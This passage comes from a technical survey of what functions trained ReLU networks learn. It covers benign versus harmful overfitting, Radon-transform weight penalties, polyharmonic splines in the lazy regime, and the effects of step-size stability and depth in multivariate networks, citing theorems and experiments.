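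If training instead continues for a time of order n² log n on evenly spaced data, the curve comes within order √(log n)/n² of the linear spline, and its excess error stays above a positive constant. Ignoring constant factors, the best stopping time for 1,000 points is about 100, while fitting the noise takes about 7 million.

In the lazy regime, this parametrisation leads to a linear spline rather than the cubic spline of the standard scaling, because the hidden weights also contribute a penalty on the slope. For a wave of frequency ω, the slope penalty grows as ω² and the curvature penalty as ω⁴. As the data become denser, fitting them requires higher frequencies, so the slope penalty increasingly determines the curve.

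Lai, Xu and colleagues suggest that some reports of benign overfitting involve unintended early stopping. Researchers often stop training a classifier once it labels every training example correctly, which can happen long before the loss reaches zero. In their experiments on synthetic data and on images, the gap between that point and the best stopping time was small with clean labels and widened as they corrupted more of the labels.

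Lai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Ability of Wide Residual Networks*, found the same contrast between early stopping and overfitting in wide residual networks, which are deeper and have connections that skip layers. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that gradient descent on deep ReLU networks can achieve optimal generalization rates with a width that grows only polynomially with depth, number of data points and number of inputs.

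Training can fail to fit the noise, however long it runs, if the steps are large, as Qiao and colleagues showed, or if the initial weights are small. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proves a result of the second kind for noisy data from a linear function of d inputs. The networks have no biases, and the data must meet restrictive conditions. If the number of data points n is at least of order d³ log d, gradient flow from small weights ends close to the least-squares fit at any width, and the excess error is of order d/n.

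Early alignment keeps the network from learning the noise. The same effect kept a network trained on three points from learning a real pattern, trapping it at a loss of 0.27. In experiments with five inputs and 10,000 units, networks interpolated small data sets but no longer did so once the data sets reached about 3,000 points. Beyond that size, their test error was close to the noise level.

### Is smoothness the reason that networks generalise?

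The common argument that overparameterised networks predict well because training selects a smooth curve among all those that fit the data is reasonable when the data are exact. It fails for noisy data with few inputs, even if training does select such a curve. Smoothness helps when the network can fit the data less closely to get a smoother curve. Joshi and colleagues note that, under mild assumptions, balancing the training error against the norm leads to the true function as the amount of data grows. The same norm gives no such guarantee when the network must pass through every point.

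Recent work suggests that smoothness can even prevent an interpolant from predicting well. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) measures smoothness by Sobolev norms, which add up the sizes of a function and its derivatives. It proves that, for a range of these norms, every interpolant whose norm is within a constant factor of the minimum keeps a positive excess error. A smooth curve that passes through a noisy output can't return to the true function immediately, so it stays wrong over a stretch comparable to the gap between data points. There are enough noisy points that these stretches cover a fixed share of the inputs. With one input, the theorem covers some penalties on the slope but none on the second derivative, so it doesn't settle whether the cubic spline predicts well.

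This argument need not apply to an interpolant that is very unsmooth in very few places. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) showed that, when the input dimension is fixed, kernel methods can overfit benignly only if the functions they learn have large enough derivatives. Their solution is a smooth curve that ignores the noise, with a narrow spike at each data point to reach the noisy output. The harmful spikes of the minimum-norm interpolant, by contrast, fill the gaps between data points. They also proved that infinitely wide ReLU networks in the lazy regime do not overfit benignly on spheres of fixed dimension, but that adding tiny, rapid oscillations to the activation function can make the overfitting benign.

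Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, achieved the same with ordinary ReLU units by changing only the network's initialization. Their inputs are distributed uniformly over a circle or higher-dimensional sphere. A small fraction of the units start with Gaussian weights and learn the smooth part of the curve. Each of the others is initially active only on a tiny patch, so it can fit one noisy output without affecting the rest of the curve. As the number of training examples grows, the training error and excess error go to zero.

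This proof requires a wide network in the lazy regime, patches that shrink at a prescribed rate, and a training time that grows roughly as n³. Ordinary initialisations don't meet these conditions. But the result shows that a ReLU network trained by gradient flow can fit noisy data exactly and still predict well with few input variables, because its curve is not smooth.

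## Does the account carry over to more inputs and more layers?

Real data usually have many inputs, and practical networks usually have several hidden layers. When only the number of inputs grows, the penalties on curvature keep their form, and the lazy regime still produces a spline with a simple formula. But unlike in one dimension, joining the data points with flat pieces does not give the smallest weights, and large steps do not reliably prevent overfitting. Adding layers is a bigger problem because it breaks the link between hidden units and corners, which the whole account depends on.

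### From corners to creases

With d inputs, a hidden unit computes a(w·x − b)₊, where x and w are vectors. We can give w length 1, because rescaling moves its length into the output weight a. The unit switches on where w·x = b, which is a line for two inputs, a plane for three, and a hyperplane in general. The network's surface has a crease there, and its slope across the crease changes by a.

With one input, three ReLU units can build a tent-shaped function that is zero outside an interval. Ongie and colleagues point out that with two or more inputs, no finite number of units in a single hidden layer can build a flat-sided hill that is zero outside a bounded region. The hill's creases would have to stop at its base, but each unit's crease runs across the whole input space.

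Weight decay still penalises the sum of |a| over the units, but this sum is harder to express in terms of the surface f. The Laplacian Δf, the sum of the second derivatives in each input direction, cannot simply replace f″, because the integral of |Δf| is infinite even for a single unit. Δf is zero except for a spike along the unit's crease, and the crease is infinitely long. We need a formula that counts each crease once, whatever its length, and distinguishes creases that cross.

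Medical scanners solve a similar problem. Each X-ray measures the total density along a line through the body, and a computer works out the density at every point from many such totals. The Radon transform is the mathematical version of these measurements. It takes a function and returns its integral over every hyperplane, labelled by the hyperplane's direction w and offset b. In a network, the known and unknown quantities change places. Δf at a point is the total slope change of all the creases that pass through it, and we want the slope change of each crease. Recovering it takes a Radon transform and d − 1 further derivatives. For sufficiently smooth f, and with a skip connection, the representation cost is

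R₁(f) = γ ∫ |R{(−Δ)^((d+1)/2) f}(w, b)| dw db, where γ = 1/(2(2π)^(d−1)).

Here R{·} is the Radon transform, and the power of the Laplacian amounts to taking d + 1 derivatives. With one input, a hyperplane is a single point and the formula reduces to ∫ |f″|. Ongie and colleagues extend the definition to surfaces with creases. For a finite network, the extended definition gives the sum of |a|, provided that no two units share a crease.

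Without a skip connection, the one-dimensional formula doesn't carry over exactly to more inputs. With one input, |x| + x has the same minimum weight norm as |x|, because the two units that make the fold can also make the slope. With two inputs, the minimum weight norm is 2 for |x₁| but 4 for |x₁| + x₂, because the units that fold the surface in one direction can't also tilt it in another.

### Which surfaces need large weights

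Ongie and colleagues' penalty involves more derivatives as the number of inputs, d, grows, so narrow spikes still incur a large penalty. Shrinking a bump to a fraction ε of its width, while keeping its height, multiplies the penalty by 1/ε for any d. The same change multiplies a more obvious penalty, the integral of (Δf)², by ε^(d−4). With more than four inputs, a network could therefore reduce this second penalty almost to zero by fitting each data point with a very narrow spike.

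The extra derivatives also make the penalty stricter. For the bump (1 − ‖x‖²)², set to zero beyond radius 1, the penalty is about 6.2 with one input and about 46 with three. With five inputs it is infinite, because the bump meets the flat region too abruptly. Raising the power from 2 to 3 makes the penalty finite with five inputs.

Ongie and colleagues prove that almost every piecewise linear surface that is zero outside a bounded region can't be built with bounded weights, even with infinitely many units. This includes the pyramid (1 − |x₁| − |x₂|)₊. Joining neighbouring data points with flat triangles, the natural counterpart of the linear spline, has a related problem, because the resulting creases generally end at data points and the creases of a finite network can't.

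A small example shows what kind of function small weights produce instead. Suppose the output is 1 at the origin and 0 at the four points (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). The pyramid fits these data but has infinite norm. Extending its sides downwards for ever gives 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, which has norm 4. The roof 1 − |x₁ + x₂|, which is level along one diagonal and slopes down on either side, has norm 2√2, or about 2.83, the smallest of any interpolant. The roof along the other diagonal, 1 − |x₁ − x₂|, has the same norm, and so does any weighted average of the two, so a minimum-norm interpolant can take any value from 0 to 1 at (0.5, 0.5).

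With one input, a penalty on the biases broke such ties if the network had a skip connection. The penalty doesn't break them here, because all the creases pass through the origin and need no bias.

### Cubed distances in the lazy regime

The derivation for nearly fixed hidden weights changes little, and the result is again a squared penalty on curvature. Jin and Montúfar prove that a wide network approaches the interpolant g that minimises

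∫ (R{(−Δ)^((d+1)/2)(g − f₀)}(w, b))² / ζ(w, b) dw db,

where f₀ is the network's initial function. As before, ζ is the initial density of creases with direction w and offset b, times the average squared length of their weight vectors. As with one input, we first have to subtract a suitable linear function from the outputs. A new condition is that the initial distribution must treat (w, b) and (−w, −b) alike.

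If ζ is constant across the data, the Radon transform drops out of the answer. This happens when the initial weight vectors have length 1 and uniformly random directions, and the biases are uniform over a range that reaches at least as far as the most distant data point. The trained function is then

f₀(x) + Σ λⱼ‖x − xⱼ‖³ + u·x + c.

The data and two side conditions, Σ λⱼ = 0 and Σ λⱼxⱼ = 0, determine the coefficients λⱼ, the vector u and the constant c. The resulting function is a polyharmonic spline, which with one input is the natural cubic spline. The formula cubes the distances for any number of inputs d. The penalty it minimizes uses higher derivatives as d grows, and shrinking a bump to ε times its width multiplies that penalty by 1/ε³, the same factor as for roughness in one dimension.

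For the five points above and f₀ = 0, symmetry gives u = 0. The coefficient is about 0.707 for the centre and −0.177 for each outer point, and the constant is about 1.707. The surface is a nearly round hill with a height of 0.43 at (0.5, 0.5), where the two roofs have heights of 0 and 1. So the choice between penalties matters at least as much here as it did for the four valley points.

Heiss and colleagues (2023, part two) describe this regime without Radon transforms. They fix the random hidden weights and write the learned function as a sum over all directions s of one-dimensional curves φₛ(s·x). Among the many ways to split a function into such curves, they choose the one with the smallest total ∫∫ φₛ″(r)² dr ds, weighted according to the initial distribution. This is a version of a generalised additive model, with infinitely many directions instead of one curve per input. It shows more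 directly how the one-dimensional result carries over, because the penalty is ordinary roughness applied along every direction. With an explicit penalty on the output weights, their theorem also covers losses other than squared error, including some non-convex ones.

### Infinitely many units, finitely many creases

When the creases can move, the most general result is for noisy stochastic gradient descent with weight decay, the setting in which Shevchenko and colleagues found at most three corners per gap. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* proves that, for any number of inputs, the learned function is still piecewise linear in the limit of infinite width and vanishing noise. It has at most 2P − 1 creases, where P is the number of ways a hyperplane can split the training inputs into two groups.

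For the five points above, P is 9. One split leaves all the points on the same side, four cut off a single outer point, and four cut off two neighbouring outer points. The learned surface therefore has at most 17 creases.

The proof groups units by the training points at which they are active. Units in the same group respond to the same combination of errors, so as the noise vanishes, those that keep sizeable weights gather along particular directions of (w, b). No two of these directions activate the same training points. Each of the P splits of the training points allows two patterns of active points, because a unit can be active on either side. The pattern with no active points drops out, which leaves 2P − 1. An infinitely wide network therefore ends up computing a function that 2P − 1 units could compute, which the paper calls effective width collapse.

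The positions of the creases depend on the scale of the data, because weight decay also acts on the biases. For the points (−10, 2) and (10, 2), the learned curve can have corners only at x = ±0.1. With both corners, the curve is a V with a tiny flat bottom, which needs slightly smaller weights than a V with a single corner at zero. If two points with equal outputs lie at x = ±a, with a less than 1, the curve has no corner.

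The bound on the number of creases weakens quickly as inputs are added. For 100 points in general position, it is 9,901 with two inputs and about 10³⁰ with 99 or more, because a hyperplane can then split the points in every possible way. The collapse of the weights depends on the unproved assumption that their distribution converges in a strong sense as the noise vanishes. The strength of weight decay must also stay above zero, whereas the one-dimensional theorem allows it to vanish.

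### Large steps with several inputs

Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, extended the bound on stable minima to several inputs. If no crease passes through a data point, an interpolant at which gradient descent can stay with step size η satisfies

Σ |aᵢ| g(wᵢ, bᵢ) ≤ 1/η − ½.

The weight g has the same form as with one input but uses the positions of the data along the direction w, so creases far from the middle of the data again count least.

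One experiment used networks of 40 units, trained on 100 random points with 20 inputs each. Larger steps led to smoother functions, and the biases grew, as expected if the creases were moving outwards. Another experiment used networks of 200 units, trained on 512 images to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Larger steps again gave smoother functions, which classified new images more accurately.

The bound is weak near the edges of the data. That was a minor gap with one input, but with many inputs most of the data can lie near the edge. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studies inputs spread uniformly over a ball of radius 1. For these inputs, the weight g falls roughly as (1 − t)^(d+2), where d is the number of inputs and t is the distance of the crease from the centre. The table compares this factor with the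 share of the data in the outer shell.

| Inputs | (1 − t)^(d+2) at t = 0.8 | Share of data more than 0.8 from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.000013 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.000000004 | 89% |

A unit can therefore cut off a small cap of the ball, rise steeply inside it, and add almost nothing to the bounded sum. With one input there are only two such caps, one at each end of the interval, but the possible number of non-overlapping caps grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d. A network with many inputs can therefore fit a large share of the data one small group at a time. Liang, Qiao and colleagues call this neural shattering.

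They used such caps to prove a lower limit on the error. The stability bound allows some functions that are so hard to learn from noisy data that no method can reduce the mean squared error faster than n^(−2/(d+1)) for n data points and d inputs. At that rate, halving the error takes about 45 times as much data with ten inputs and about 50 million times as much with 50. For networks with small weights, by contrast, the gap between training error and error on new data shrinks as about n^(−1/4) for any number of inputs. Small weights and flat minima lead to similar penalties on a curve, but their guarantees are very different when there are many inputs.

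Stable minima still generalise given enough data. The same paper proves that the gap between training error and error on new data shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Even with one input, Qiao and colleagues' rate of n^(−4/5) holds only in the interior of the data. Over the whole range, including the edges, no method can beat n^(−1/2) for this class.

Training does find shattered solutions. Liang, Qiao and colleagues fitted 2,048 units to 512 noisy samples of a linear function of ten inputs, with a noise variance of 1. With a step size of 0.9, each unit ended up active on at most about 10% of the data. The mean squared distance from the true function was 1.105, about what we would expect from a network that had fitted the noise. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, it was 0.055. (The two runs differ in both step size and weight decay. Since small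 steps alone allow even more overfitting, though, weight decay is the likely reason for the better fit.)

### The shape of the data

Whether large steps help therefore depends on where the data lie. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) analyse the extreme cases in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*. If all the inputs lie on the surface of a sphere, a separate unit can separate each one from the rest. Any set of n outputs with magnitude at most D then has an interpolant with a sharpness of at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n. For 1,000 random labels of ±1, this bound is 1.003, so gradient descent with a step size of up to about 1.99 can stay at a network that has memorised pure noise. No interpolant can have a sharpness below 1, so this minimum is almost as flat as possible.

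Data with many inputs may lie on a few flat, low-dimensional pieces. Along a piece of dimension m, only the part of w that points along the piece affects how a unit's output changes. If the piece is a line, for example, a crease that crosses it meets it at a single point, however many inputs there are. The guarantee therefore improves to about n^(−1/(2m+4)), with m replacing the number of inputs.

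In experiments with 50 inputs, networks trained on data from a sphere fitted the noise almost completely, with a squared distance from the true function of 1.02 for a noise variance of 1. When the data lay on a union of 20 lines, the same training recipe gave a squared distance of 0.07, and many units stayed active on 10% to 40% of the data.

Real images seem to fall between these cases. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues compared 30,000 images of handwritten digits with as many random Gaussian inputs, using the same target function for both. Networks soon fitted the noise on the Gaussian inputs but did not fit it for tens of thousands of steps on the digits. The largest errors on the digits occurred at outlying images, which a hyperplane can separate from most of the others. The one-dimensional theory predicts the same pattern near the ends of the data.

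### Is training minimising anything on real images?

In *Does SGD Implicitly Optimize for Smoothness?* (2020), Volhejn and Lampert used handwritten digits to test whether training tends to find smooth functions, without assuming a particular theory. For each of the 45 pairs of digits, they trained networks with one hidden layer of 256 units to output −1 for one digit and 1 for the other. They used stochastic gradient descent without weight decay, started from very small weights, and stopped when the loss reached 0.00001.

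They compared four measures. Two depend on slopes: the average steepness at test images, and the total rise and fall of the output along a straight path between two images. The other two depend on changes in slope: the total change of the gradient along such a path, and the sum of |v|‖w‖ over the units. This sum equals Ongie and colleagues' cost if no creases coincide.

The first test was to add training data. The smoothest interpolant can only get rougher as it has to pass through more points, so a measure that training minimises should rise every time. Both measures based on changes in slope rose every time in every digit pair, with a rank correlation of 1. The correlation was only 0.16 for steepness and 0.07 for rise and fall. A measure could also rise for other reasons, such as weights growing because there is more to fit, so passing this test is weaker evidence for a measure than failing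 it is against one.

In a second, more informative test, Volhejn and Lampert added each measure to the loss as a penalty and checked how much smoother the network could become while still fitting the data. The penalties reduced the two slope measures by about 70% (for rise and fall, 70% of the amount above the smallest possible value), so training had clearly not been minimising them. The measures based on changes in slope fell by only about 10%, with the sum of |v|‖w‖ going from 12.84 to 11.57.

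This result agrees well with the theorems on small initial weights, in which the learned norm was often close to the minimum without reaching it. Volhejn and Lampert acknowledge that it doesn't prove the norm is nearly minimal, because the penalised training may have missed much smoother networks. The result may also depend on their very small initial weights.

### What a second hidden layer changes

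With two hidden layers, creases no longer have to be straight or endless. The pyramid needs only a few units:

(1 − Σ ((xᵢ)₊ + (−xᵢ)₊))₊.

The first layer computes the terms of the sum, and a single unit in the second layer sets the output to zero wherever the sum exceeds 1. This ends the creases at the foot of the pyramid, which no unit in a one-layer network can do.

Ongie and colleagues use this kind of difference to show that the number of layers affects how large the weights must be. They give a function of two inputs that a network with two hidden layers can represent with small weights, but that would require infinite total weight size with one hidden layer. Nacson and colleagues prove a similar result for step size. For any fixed step size, stable networks with one hidden layer can't approximate the pyramid arbitrarily well if it lies within the range of the data. In their experiment,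 gradient descent converged to the pyramid with two hidden layers.

The penalties derived for one hidden layer can't apply unchanged to deeper networks, because they rule out functions that deeper networks learn easily. Deeper networks may still favour smooth functions in some other sense. Nacson and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Ma and Ying that limits how steep a network of any depth can be at a stable minimum. But that limit depends on the size of the first layer's weights, which can be large, and it concerns slopes, which training did not minimise in Volhejn and Lampert's experiments.
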